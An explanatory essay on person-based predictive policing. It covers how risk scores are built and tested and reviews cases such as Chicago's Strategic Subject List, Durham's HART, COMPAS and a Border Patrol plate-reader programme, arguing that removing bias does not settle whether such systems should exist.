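# Predictive policing by machine learning: why removing bias does not settle whether the system should exist

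## What is predictive policing, and how does a person get a risk score?

Predictive policing means using statistics on past crime to estimate where crime will happen or who will be involved, and using those estimates to direct police. In practice, a computer model uses old reports, arrests and convictions to flag a street corner or a person for attention before anything new has happened. RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed the field for police departments in *Predictive Policing* (2013) and sorted the methods into four kinds: forecasts of where and when crimes will happen, forecasts of who will offend, forecasts of who will become a victim, and techniques for matching likely culprits to past crimes. The fourth kind is ordinary detective work with more data.

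Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime is likely, typically as a map with a few squares for the evening shift to drive through. Person-based prediction forecasts how likely a named individual is to commit a crime or become a victim of one. Place-based prediction raises problems too, since people live in the squares, but the forecast isn't about any particular resident. Most of what follows is about person-based prediction, because a forecast about a named individual can lead to a night in jail or a year in prison for that person. Courts, probation services and parole boards use the same kind of estimate as the police, often from similar records, so the discussion covers them as much as the police.

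Officials usually receive the forecast as a risk score, a number or band indicating how likely a person is to have a recorded outcome, such as rearrest within two years.

### From old records to a decision

Suppose a county wants risk scores for people the police have just arrested, to help judges decide whom to release before trial. *The Present and Future of AI in Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Chouldechova and Lum, 2020) describes how developers build such a tool. Developers follow much the same stages when they build one for a police list or a parole board.

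Developers begin with records of people who passed through the justice system in certain places during certain years. They then choose the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. For scores used before trial, this is normally a missed court date or a new arrest. Agencies only have records of the crimes they learn about, so the target is often an arrest rather than a crime. Critics cited by Chouldechova and Lum say this skews the result, because a white person who reoffends is less likely to be arrested than a person of colour who reoffends.

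Developers next choose the features, the facts about each person that the model uses to make its prediction. Common ones are age, the number of earlier arrests, and answers to interview questions about housing or drug use. A developer may use only features with some theory behind them or include all the data the county has.

In training, a program works out how much weight to give each feature, usually by regression, which searches for the weights that would have predicted the old outcomes best. In an invented example, s = −2.2 + 0.2 × (number of earlier arrests) + 0.45 (if the person is out of work), and the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which converts s to a value between 0 and 1. Somebody with a job and no earlier arrests scores 10%. Somebody with three earlier arrests and no job has s = −1.15 and scores 24%. Developers often adjust the weights by hand afterwards, for example by rounding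 them or removing one that would lower the score of a person with a longer criminal record.

Thresholds then turn the score into a category. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment*, a guide for practitioners, includes an example tool that gives up to two points each for things like age at sentencing, employment and support from family. A total of 0 to 2 is low risk, 3 to 5 moderate, and 6 to 8 high. The guide pairs a score of 6 with a reoffending rate of 60%, but the average rate for the high-risk group is 80%. A busy official may well read only the category, and so take a person who scored 6 to have an 80% risk of reoffending instead of 60%.

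The Bureau of Justice Assistance acknowledges that research offers little guidance on where to set the cut-offs between risk levels. It advises agencies to consider their own resources, since a tool that labels more people high-risk than staff can manage doesn't help set priorities. This is sensible administration, but it means that the same person can be labeled high risk in one county and moderate risk in the next because the second county has fewer probation officers.

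Nothing happens to the person until this point. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021) lists uses at nearly every stage, from extra surveillance or a search before any arrest to detention, bail, sentencing and parole. The person may be visited by an officer, stopped in the street, jailed for some weeks before trial, or given a longer sentence. The score does not determine which, and a court could respond to the same 24% by texting the person about the hearing date or by jailing them.

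When police act on predictions, they create new records, which are then used to make the next predictions. This is called a feedback loop. Chouldechova and Lum describe how one could arise before trial. Software that monitors people on release would catch minor violations of their conditions that nobody records today. More people would then be counted as failing on release, predicted failure rates would rise, and a county could cite the higher rates as grounds for supervising or detaining more people.

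### What a score of 24% says about someone

In simplified form, a risk score works like a lookup in a very large file. For example, a 22-year-old man might come before a court with two earlier arrests and no fixed address. If the file contains 1,000 past people with the same recorded features, and police rearrested 240 of them within two years, his score is 24%.

Risk scores rely on actuarial inference, which means judging one person by how often an outcome occurred among people with similar recorded features. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, compared it to the work of a life insurance statistician, who tabulates deaths in a population to find the risk at each age. Regression follows the same reasoning with more complex calculations. Few people match 1,000 others in a database on every feature, so the model also uses data from people who match on only some.

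The 24% is a fact about the 1,000. If nothing important has changed since, it is also a decent guide to the next 1,000 people like them, and a court or police force that handles thousands of people can plan around it. It is much less informative about the man himself. It doesn't show whether he belongs with the 240 or the 760, or that he has already done anything beyond what was in the file.

The same man can have more than one correct score. Suppose the file also shows who had a job. Of the 1,000 people, 400 had one, and police rearrested 60 of them, or 15%. The other 600 had none, and police rearrested 180, or 30%. If the man has a job, adding the employment column lowers his score from 24% to 15%, though nothing about him has changed. Both figures are accurate rates for groups he belongs to, and someone chose between them at the features stage, long before his arrest.

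A risk score also does not explain why the risk is high. In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Stevenson and Cox (2026) ask what "high risk" describes, and give the example of a starving person alone with somebody else's sandwich. The risk of theft is high because of the situation, and the obvious remedy is food. Unless hunger is among the features, a risk score cannot distinguish this case from one in which the person would steal the sandwich even when well fed.

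Some philosophers and judges object altogether to inferring a person's risk from observations of other people. They say it violates the right to be treated as an individual, which is roughly the claim that the state may burden a person only on grounds suitably tied to that person's own conduct. The exact content of this right is disputed. Jorgensen points out that no amount of data cleaning would answer the objection, since all of these tools rely on observations of other people.

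### From the Chicago parole tables to machine learning

Risk scoring began before computers. In 1926, prisoners in Illinois murdered a deputy warden during an escape, and police who searched the office afterwards found letters about the sale of parole for cash and favours. According to Stevenson and Cox, the governor responded by appointing a commission of experts, including Ernest Burgess, a University of Chicago sociologist who had to brush up on statistics by sitting in on a colleague's class.

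Burgess used the records of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons to compare their outcomes on 21 items, including type of offence, nationality and "social type" (hobo and ne'er-do-well were categories). A man got one point for each item on which men in his category had violated parole less often than average. Burgess then grouped the men by points and calculated each group's violation rate. In the table that Schuessler reprints, the rate was 1.5% for men with 16 or more points and 76% for men with four or fewer. The 110 men with exactly 11 points had a rate of 22.7%, which is close to the rate for our invented defendant. That figure combines 13.6% for minor violations and 9.1% for major ones, so the same men would have looked less than half as risky if Burgess had chosen major violations as his target variable. With only 110 men in the group, chance alone could easily move the 22.7%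 by eight percentage points in either direction.

Illinois began using the method in 1933. According to Laune's *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability*, the state employed sociologists to apply it to all the male prisoners of the state penitentiary who were coming up for parole. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, describes the reports that the parole board received, which placed inmate A in a group in which 1.5% violate parole, B in a group with 30%, and C in a group with 85%. Burgess wrote that it was still an open question whether C would be one of the 85 in 100 who violate parole or one of the 15 who do not.

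Stevenson and Cox argue that the project grew out of eugenic criminology, the belief that an inferior class of people, defective from birth, commits most crime, and that the scores were a way to rank prisoners between the "normal" and the incorrigible. Burgess did belong to the American Eugenics Society, but his own research mostly concerned neighbourhoods and social conditions. Stevenson and Cox admit that their case rests largely on indirect signs in the language and purpose of the tools. They also say that bad origins do not by themselves condemn present use. A narrower suspicion remains, that people can easily come to read "high risk" as a statement about what kind of person someone is, when it describes a group's record.

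For decades only Illinois used actuarial tools. They spread in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment*, and relied on fixed (or "static") factors such as criminal history. These factors predict fairly well, but Public Safety Canada's *Advances in offender risk assessment* notes that an offender who has one has it for good. A 40-year-old cannot change his age at first arrest, for example. Later tools added changeable ("dynamic") factors such as employment, drug use and the company a person keeps, so that a score could fall as well as rise and could help identify problems to treat. Laune had tried a version of this in the 1930s with tests of prisoners' attitudes. The newest tools in the Bureau's history also track a person through supervision and treatment.

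Chouldechova and Lum regard machine learning as a family of techniques for producing actuarial tools, and count the old points systems as simple members of that family. Newer models differ from those systems in the number of features they use and in their form. Philadelphia's probation service, for example, has used a model that cannot be reduced to a list of weights. Such models can find patterns that no one thought to look for, but, as Jorgensen notes, a pattern may be an accident of one dataset. The method is still Burgess's, which predicts what a person will do from the records of similar people. American courts now use it routinely. Stevenson and Cox count more than 1,000 counties that use risk assessment for bail and at least 27 states that use it in sentencing.

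### Base rates, false positives and calibration

Burgess's table, which covers 1,000 men, is small enough to show how people judge such tools. Multiplying each group's size by its violation rate and adding the results gives about 285 men who violated parole. That 28.5% is the base rate, meaning how common an outcome is in the whole group. A parole board with no table could guess that every man would succeed and be wrong about 285 times in 1,000. The table has to produce fewer errors than that to improve on the guess.

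Suppose the board uses the table to flag every man with six points or fewer as high risk. A false positive is a person flagged as high risk for whom the predicted outcome does not occur.

| Flag men with | Men flagged | Violated parole | False positives | Violators missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points or fewer | 25 | 19 | 6 | 266 |
| 6 points or fewer | 110 | 76 | 34 | 209 |
| 9 points or fewer | 397 | 202 | 195 | 83 |

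With a threshold of six points, the board makes 243 mistakes (34 false positives and 209 missed violators), compared with 285 if it predicts that no one will violate parole. That is an improvement of about 15%, but it overstates the table's accuracy because Burgess built the table from the same men's records. The figure is typical of the period. Schuessler reports a study of 22 published tables in which the average gain over the base rate was 16%, because most prisoners fell into groups whose rates were close to the average. Moving the threshold to nine points catches far more violators, but it also holds 195 men who would have kept their parole. The statistics can't determine which threshold is correct, because that depends on how many men the board is willing to hold needlessly for each violation prevented.

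A risk score cannot be a false positive until someone applies a threshold to it. Whether or not police later arrest a man with a 24% score, that outcome alone does not make the score wrong. Scores are instead tested for calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk have the outcome in every group. Each group has to be checked because a tool can be right on average while overstating the risk for women and understating it for men. Calibration is one of several standards, which can conflict, that people use when they discuss debiasing. Debiasing means changing the data, model or thresholds to reduce differences in treatment or error between demographic groups.

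Calibration can also get worse over time. A researcher named Hakeem followed 1,108 people paroled in Illinois in 1939 and 1940 and found that they violated parole less often than the state's table predicted, by about 13% on average. A later study of 8,013 men found the same pattern, and its author, Lloyd Ohlin, proposed updating the table every year. Schuessler noted that the table reflected past cases and could not anticipate change. The law article *Danger Ahead* calls the modern form of this problem "zombie predictions". A model trained on data from an older bail system doesn't account for reforms that have since made people more likely to appear in court, so it may overstate their risk.

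### How much the score decides

Two agencies can run identical software and hand over very different amounts of the decision. It helps to separate three degrees of automation.

At the lowest degree, the score is one item in a file. The Illinois parole board also had a psychiatrist's report, the prisoner's criminal history, news of any job waiting outside and a hearing with the prisoner, and Burgess warned that the tables would fail in their purpose if the board used them "too mechanically". English judges see risk scores in much the same way, inside the pre-sentence report that a probation officer writes. Ugwudike's *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms* (2025) cites official figures for 2022 in which 89% of the immediate prison sentences proposed in these reports matched the actual sentence. Some of that agreement may be deference, but the officer and the judge look at the same offence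 and the same record, and might agree nine times in ten without any score. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges in Virginia, whose sentencing tool has a reputation as a national model, varied a great deal in how they used it.

A score has more influence when it sets the default. The agency decides in advance what each risk band leads to, for example release without conditions for low risk and weekly check-ins for moderate risk, and that is what happens unless an official changes it. A judge can still depart from the default but may have to explain why. *Danger Ahead* stresses that the rules connecting scores to outcomes contain moral judgements that get little public scrutiny. A county that assigns weekly check-ins to a score of 24% has decided how much liberty a person should lose for a roughly one-in-four chance of rearrest, and it has decided this for every future defendant.

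At the highest degree of automation, the score triggers action by itself. For example, software might each night add everyone with a score above 30% to a list for home visits, which officers work through the next day. In 2013 RAND called it a myth that the computer would do everything, and stressed how much human work goes into collecting data, checking results and acting on them. People would do such work here too, cleaning the data and driving to the homes, but none of them would consider whether a particular person should get a visit.

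The usual safeguard is human oversight, a rule that a person must review a system's recommendations and may overrule them. On paper, this rules out the highest degree, in which the system's output triggers action automatically. In practice, a tool can move from one degree to another without any change to its code. If a reviewer has two minutes for each case and accepts every recommendation, the recommendations in effect trigger action, even if they were meant only as defaults.

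## How have police and courts used risk scores about individuals?

Police and courts have used risk scores about individuals to choose whom to visit at home, whom to stop on the road, whom to prosecute and whom to keep in prison. A score's effect on a person depended heavily on the instructions that came with it, so an account of each case needs to cover who got a score, what data it used, what officials did next, what the person learned about it, and how the system ended. The endings matter to the larger argument because critics have mostly attacked these systems for treating racial groups unequally, but the systems usually closed for other reasons.

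### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago police began estimating who would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model, and federal grants of $3.8 million paid for the work. The police called the first five versions the Strategic Subject List and the sixth the Crime and Victimization Risk Model.

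According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), everyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years got a score, whether or not the arrest involved violence. In July 2018 that meant 399,412 people. Someone arrested once for speeding could have a score, but a gunshot survivor with no arrests could not, because the police gave identification numbers only to people they had arrested and fingerprinted. This was an odd gap, since the model was supposed to predict victims and used past gunshot injuries as a feature.

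The other features included age at latest arrest, arrests for violence and for illegal weapons, and whether the person's involvement in crime was rising. Younger people scored higher. The fifth version also used drug arrests and gang affiliation, which the sixth left out. The model treated arrests the same whether or not they led to a conviction, so an assault arrest still counted toward a man's score after a court acquitted him.

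Police used the scores in a "custom notification" programme. The Daily Herald reported that police and outreach workers visited people whom the department considered likely to shoot someone or be shot. The stated aim was to connect them with social services, but under the department's own orders, a person who had received a visit could face harsher charges after a later arrest. District commanders could also use the score as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, where outside agencies could read them.

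The model's target variable combined victims and offenders, so a high score could mean that a person was in danger, dangerous, or both. An officer could treat the same score as a reason to offer help or to press for a prison sentence.

Few of the people using the scores seem to have understood them. Every sworn officer could look them up, but two commanders told the inspectors that they knew of no formal training on them. One commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but in the department's data, 16.3% were confirmed gang members. The scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019, so someone who had stayed out of trouble that whole time still had the score from 2016.

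The inspectors described no procedure for contesting a score. The Chicago Sun-Times obtained a version of the list in 2017 after a long legal fight with the department, and reported that it included people never charged with a violent crime or illegal gun possession.

The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal grant ended. They had no plan to fund it themselves and had not received the model from the institute that built it. The inspector general raised six concerns: unreliable scores, poor training, loose control over access, penalties attached to arrests without convictions, missing evaluations and the lack of a plan to sustain the work. Race was not among them, and according to a footnote, the demographic make-up of the people with scores matched that of arrests in the city. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, did object that the databases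 held disproportionately many people of colour, and it cited a study that had found them ineffective. It had made those complaints years before the shutdown, and the programme continued until the money ran out.

### Pasco County's list of "prolific offenders"

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used much less technology. From 2011 it kept a list of "prolific offenders" under a programme called Intelligence-Led Policing, and sent deputies to check on them. A separate part of the programme covered schoolchildren whom the office considered "at risk". *Operation Tepito* (2023), a report by an Australian police watchdog, the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, lists arrest histories, school grades and histories of abuse among the data on young people. According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program*, deputies graded pupils on an Excel spreadsheet,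 partly for things that had happened to them, so being a victim could bring a child closer to police attention.

Deputies visited people on the list at home, often many times. A newspaper counted more than 12,500 checks across the county, according to Brewminate. One former deputy described the instructions as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." Robert Jones, whose teenage son was a target, told FOX 13 News that deputies came to his home hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016. They arrested his son 16 times and Jones six times, once over long grass and once over the house numbers on a home he was renting.

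In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2021), the sheriff's office denied running a "predictive policing program that focuses on future crimes" and said it used a person's criminal history, or a pupil's classification as at risk, to guide its work. But choosing people in this way is still person-based prediction, even when it is done with a spreadsheet.

Residents had trouble finding out how the list worked. The office withheld documents from a Muslim civil rights group, and a Florida appeals court later ruled that this broke the state's public records law, according to Southern Legal Counsel, the firm that led the case.

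Four residents sued the Pasco County sheriff in 2021 with the help of the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm. Their claims, summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*, concerned freedom of assembly, due process and unreasonable searches. The sheriff settled in December 2024, just before trial. Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*, the institute's own announcement, reports that the sheriff admitted repeated constitutional violations, agreed to pay a six-figure sum and promised never to resume the programme. According to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024), he admitted that deputies had exceeded the implied permission that lets anyone walk up and knock on a front door.

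None of these claims depended on race, so the residents' case would have been just as strong if deputies had harassed white, black and Hispanic families at equal rates.

### Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool

Police in Durham, in north-east England, used a more sophisticated model for a gentler purpose. Criminologists at the University of Cambridge built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with the local force, which began using it in 2016 on people held on suspicion of an offence. The tool helped officers decide who could join Checkpoint, a programme that offered help with problems such as drug use or homelessness. Suspects who completed it avoided prosecution.

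The developers trained HART on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, using 34 features, most of them about past offending (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*). HART was a random forest of 509 decision trees, each of which sorted a person by a series of yes-or-no questions and then voted for high, moderate or low risk. "High" meant that the person was likely to commit a serious offence such as murder or robbery within two years, "moderate" meant a less serious offence, and "low" meant none. The 2018 WIRED article *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* gives the example of a 24-year-old with a history of violence who received 414 votes for high, 87 for moderate and 8 for low, and was later convicted of murder.

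The forecast mattered because only people in the moderate band could join Checkpoint and so avoid prosecution. Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, told the University of Cambridge that the worst error would be to forecast low risk for someone who turned out to be high risk, so the team designed the model to avoid that mistake 98% of the time. This choice wrongly places more people in the high band, which excluded them from Checkpoint. The designers could defend this trade-off, but they were deciding whose interests should give way, and the suspects had no part in the decision.

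Officers made the final decision. In the early period they also had to record their own forecast for each case, and only 55.5% of these matched the model's, so officers were not simply copying it. Urwin told members of parliament that officers did go against the model but had no figures on how often.

The force assessed 12,200 people a total of 22,265 times, according to records that the campaign group Fair Trials obtained and reported in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled*. About one in seven assessments rated the person high risk. The group could not establish whether the force had ever told these people that an algorithm had influenced the decision to charge them. WIRED did find that officers read Checkpoint candidates a script inviting them to join "a research study". The force refused to publish the algorithm's code but said it would show it to a regulator.

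Concerns about bias did lead to changes at Durham. Two of the 34 features came from the suspect's postcode. An academic review that Urwin co-wrote in 2017 acknowledged that postcodes could stand in for poverty and start a feedback loop. The force then began removing one of the postcode features. It had also been using Mosaic, a product of the credit-reference company Experian that sorts households into types with names like "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". Big Brother Watch (2019), a privacy campaign group, found that the force dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the group exposed its use in 2018.

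Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that the force kept using HART until September 2020, then stopped because of the resources needed to keep refining the model and to meet the demands of ethical and legal oversight. Fair Trials puts the end in 2021. Bias may have been an indirect cause, since checking for it would have been part of that oversight, but the force had already responded to the complaint about poorer areas by changing the data.

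### The New South Wales Suspect Target Management Plan

Police in New South Wales, Australia, introduced the Suspect Target Management Plan in 2000. Local commands chose people they suspected would reoffend, and officers then stopped, searched and visited them to deter them. The state's Law Enforcement Conduct Commission spent five years examining how police applied the plan to children. It looked closely at 133 people under 18, with an average age of 16, whom police were managing under the plan between November 2020 and May 2021.

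By then police had a computer system that calculated a "Crime Severity Index" for each person. Each offence was worth 185 points minus its rank in an official list of offences by seriousness, so murder, ranked first, was worth 184. Police added up the points from the person's charges, counting them in full even if a court had dismissed them, and gave less weight to other records, such as intelligence reports. The system listed people with more than 400 points as possible targets.

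It also counted the same incident more than once. An offence ranked 40th was worth 145 points, so three charges for that offence over a single fight would total 435, before any points for the report of the fight. The police acknowledged the double counting and said the threshold of 400 allowed for it.

The police used the index to find likely reoffenders, and called charges the most reliable measure of how likely someone was to reoffend. Yet they told the Commission that the index was neither a risk assessment nor a crime model. This was correct by the usual definition, because the index measures the seriousness of a person's recent record and does not give a probability.

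In practice, officers could ignore the index. Of the 128 children whose scores the Commission could find, 38 had fewer than 400 points and five had none. For 11 of those 38, the written justification did not match the child's history of charges. In a 2023 police survey of intelligence officers, nobody relied on the score alone, and between a quarter and a third used only local knowledge. This practice is close to the bottom of the scale of automation from the previous section, but the officers' wide discretion did not make the treatment milder.

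Police visited one child's home 103 times in six months. They visited another, a 17-year-old in state care whom they knew to have threatened self-harm, 65 times between April and September 2021, 44 of them after 9 p.m. On one day in June officers came four times, first at 12:40 a.m. and last at 10:05 p.m. His official plan did not list home visits, and he never got the youth programme referral that it did list. When another family objected that police had already been that day, an officer replied, "we can do as many STMP checks as we want." The Commission could find no statutory power for such checks.

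Police notified some of the children by letter, but the letters did not make clear what a child agreed to by signing, and only four mentioned home visits. From July 2022 a revised letter explained that the plan was not a court order and that a child could ask for a meeting about it. People had no right of appeal and, according to Mondaq's *NSW Police to discontinue use of Suspect Target Management Plans (STMPs)*, no legal basis for challenging their placement on the plan.

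Bias was a bigger issue here than in Chicago, Pasco or Durham. Police had identified 64 of the 133 children (48%) as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, compared with about 4.5% of people aged 12 to 25 in the state. The police pointed out that the index did not take Aboriginal status into account. The Commission replied, in effect, that a selection process that ignored the causes of unequal contact with the police could only repeat that inequality. The Commission also objected to the frequency of visits, searches that may have been unlawful, the neglect of children's disabilities and mental health, and the lack of any proper check on whether the plan reduced offending. In its view, more training or a revised policy would not solve these problems.

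In May 2023 the Commission sent the police a draft stating that their conduct amounted to "agency maladministration", a legal term for unreasonable, oppressive or discriminatory official practice. By October the police had stopped applying the plan to children, and they announced it would end for adults in December. The Commission then decided that it did not need to make a formal finding. *Ending the STMP* (2024), by PIAC, a legal centre that had campaigned against the plan, argues that the timing let the police avoid such a finding. The police said they were developing a replacement.

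### COMPAS in bail, sentencing and parole

Northpointe, now called Equivant, sold the best-known American risk score, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), to courts, prisons and probation agencies in several states. The people it scores are already defendants or prisoners, and unlike the families in Pasco County, they know that an official is about to make a decision about them.

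Staff fill in a questionnaire of 137 items, partly from the criminal record and partly from an interview. Some items cover things outside the person's control, such as whether a parent ever went to prison. Race is not an item. The software then ranks the person against a comparison group on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 8 means the person falls in the eighth tenth of that group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending.

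Judges in Broward County, Florida, received COMPAS risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial. In Wisconsin, the scores appeared in the reports that judges read before sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty there in 2013 to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after police linked the car to a shooting. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk when refusing probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis could see his scores but not how the software had weighed his answers, because the company treated that as a trade secret. He challenged the sentence partly on that ground and lost.

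Parole boards have used the scores too. In 2017 the lawyer Rebecca Wexler described how New York's parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation, after he received a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez worked out that an official had answered one of the questions about him wrongly. He had trouble showing that the mistake mattered because he couldn't find out how much weight the question carried. The board released him at a later hearing, although the score still hadn't been corrected.

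COMPAS has also faced the field's best-known accusation of racial bias, a 2016 report by the investigative newsroom ProPublica that the software was biased against black defendants. A long statistical dispute followed, and courts continued to use COMPAS. This suggests that measured disparity is not usually why such systems are shut down.

### The US Border Patrol and the roads

In November 2025 the Associated Press revealed a Border Patrol programme that looks for suspects using car journeys instead of criminal records. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a network of cameras that photograph licence plates along American roads, many of them hidden inside traffic barrels. Software searches the records for unusual journeys, based on where a car came from, where it went and which route it took. Agents can also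 treat a rental car, a back road or a short trip to the border region as suspicious. The data include anyone who drives past the cameras, some of which are far from the border, including several around Detroit.

Agents who find a journey suspicious may ask local police to stop the car. The police then look for a minor traffic offence to use as the official reason. Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Texas, testified that the state's traffic code offered "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". In 2022 Babb pulled over Alek Schott, a Houston man who had stayed overnight in a town some 80 miles from the Mexican border and driven to a business meeting with a colleague. Deputies kept him by the roadside for more than an hour, searched the car and found nothing.

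The consequences can outlast the traffic stop. In February 2025, at Border Patrol's request, a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Gutierrez Lugo drove parcels from immigrant families in South Carolina to Mexico. The search turned up no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said had come from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges. His employer estimates that clearing his name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000 in legal fees.

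Drivers generally don't learn why police picked them. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because the traffic offence walls off the real reason. Former officials told the reporters that the agency had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about its cameras. Nobody has published how many drivers police have stopped this way, or how many were carrying anything illegal. One former agent claimed an 85% success rate once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official elsewhere in the agency knew of no seizure based on travel patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's car, Babb said this happened "nine times out of 10".

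The programme has since turned out to use more than travel data. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* identified Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which analyse people's financial activity and pass tips to local police. According to The New Republic, the case that exposed them began when police stopped Kyle Olson as he drove across Montana, saying that something obstructed his licence plate. He later faced a charge of drunk driving, and then received a government document, of a kind that people in his position rarely see, in which a Border Patrol agent explained the stop. This work is person-based prediction in the full sense, because financial records belong to a named person, whereas a licence plate identifies only a vehicle.

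Customs and Border Protection, Border Patrol's parent agency, says that strict policies, federal law and constitutional protections govern its use of plate readers. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports a letter in which Senator Edward Markey wrote that surveillance on this scale chills lawful expression and raises serious constitutional concerns. Schott is suing, represented by the law firm that also represented the Pasco families. The objections are mainly to secrecy, pretext and the surveillance of people who are not under suspicion, and they would apply equally to a system that chose drivers of every race in proportion.

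### Britain after HART

Person-based prediction continued in Britain after HART ended. The ethics study *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* discusses two other widely used tools. Every police force in England and Wales uses the Active Risk Management System, and probation services use the Offender Assessment System to estimate the risk of reoffending.

Avon and Somerset Police, the force that covers Bristol, created at least 23 models for risks ranging from burglary to missing a court date, according to *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, a 2026 article by the journalists Wilding and Burgess. A police data scientist said at an event in 2022 that he combined data to produce "a lovely risk score for everybody". Two of the models scored children for their risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. At first, these two used data from many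 public bodies, including records of school absences, mental health concerns, rent arrears and free school meals.

Bristol's child protection staff stopped using those two models by 2023 because they no longer trusted them. When the police tried to extend the scores to neighbouring councils, they could not get the councils' data, so they rebuilt the models on police records alone. Recent victims of sexual offences then scored below people who had committed burglaries. Nobody kept a record of the decision to stop, and reviewers who wanted to test the models could not find the code.

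The force still uses its Offender Management App, which was designed to hold data on around 300,000 people. The force's latest figures, from 2025, show that the app's model identifies one in three of the people who go on to offend, and that one in four of the people it flags do not offend. John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, asked the force in early 2024 how it was using his data, and it refused to say. After he hired lawyers, the force confirmed that he was on the app. In 2025 it told him that he had no risk score because police had not linked him to any offence in the previous two years. He still does not know what else the app holds about him, and has given notice of a legal challenge.

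In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch disclosed that the UK Ministry of Justice was working on a Homicide Prediction Project, later renamed "Sharing data to improve risk assessment", to estimate which people were likely to kill. Statewatch said the data covered people with no convictions, including victims. Officials denied this and described the project as research. Andy Marsh, who ran the Avon and Somerset force when it built many of its models, now heads the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales. He has said the college is examining about 100 AI tools already in use, including some for predictive policing, and wants to spread the ones that work.

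### What the cases share, and where bias came in

| System | What ended it | Part played by bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago's Strategic Subject List | Federal grant ran out, 2019 | Absent from the inspector general's concerns |
| Pasco County's programme | Lawsuit over harassment and searches, 2024 | None in the residents' claims |
| Durham's HART | Cost of upkeep and oversight, 2020 | Led to changes in the data; the tool stayed |
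| New South Wales plan | Watchdog's draft report, 2023 | One of several grounds |
| Avon and Somerset's child exploitation models | Staff found them inaccurate, by 2023 | None on record |
| COMPAS | Still in use | The main public complaint |
| Border Patrol programme | Still running in September 2026 | Secondary to privacy and pretext |

In most of these cases, officials imposed some burden on people without charging them with anything new, such as a visit at 2:30 in the morning, a search at the roadside or a citation for long grass. HART and COMPAS instead scored suspects, defendants or prisoners, and the score affected what happened to them in a process that had already begun. These people at least had a case, and usually a lawyer, through which they might object, whereas a child on the New South Wales plan had no charge or hearing.

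All of these cases involved some secrecy, but the degree varied. Loomis and Rodríguez knew their scores but not the weights behind them. Some of the Australian children were notified by letter. Pegram learned that he was on a list only with the help of solicitors. Even people who knew their scores could seldom challenge them, because a successful challenge requires knowing which recorded facts produced the score and reaching someone with the authority to change it.

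New South Wales is the clearest exception in the table on the reasons for closure, and London may be another. London's Gangs Matrix, a police database introduced in 2012, ranked people as red, amber or green for their supposed risk of violence. The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission cites October 2017 figures showing 3,806 people on it, 78% of them young African men, and an Amnesty International finding that about 40% had no record of involvement in violent crime. In 2022 the Metropolitan Police settled a legal challenge centred on racial disparity and the right to private life, conceding that it had run the database unlawfully. It has since closed the database.

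The reasons police give for closing these systems are weak evidence of why they closed. A police force would rather say that a tool cost too much than that it was unjust, and both Pasco's sheriff and the New South Wales police backed down just before a court or a watchdog could rule against them. Years of complaints about race may also have made the systems harder to defend. Hardly anyone measured bias properly, so a measured disparity could rarely have been the reason for a closure. Avon and Somerset compared the average scores of white people and people of colour, but an outside auditor pointed out that this does not test whether a model produces discriminatory results.

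Whatever the true reasons for closing these systems, they affect whether police bring them back. A force that closes a system for lack of money can reopen it when money arrives, and one that closes it for inaccuracy can wait for a better model. Chicago's police told the inspector general that they might build new programmes to predict who would be involved in violence. The New South Wales police were already preparing a replacement when they closed their plan, and only Pasco's sheriff promised never to start again.

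## What can removing bias from a prediction system achieve?

Removing bias from a prediction system can reduce any of three separate faults, depending on what people mean by "bias". Police records may reflect where officers looked more than where crime happened. The target variable may be arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. The model may also make more mistakes about one group than about another. Repairing one of these faults usually leaves the other two in place.

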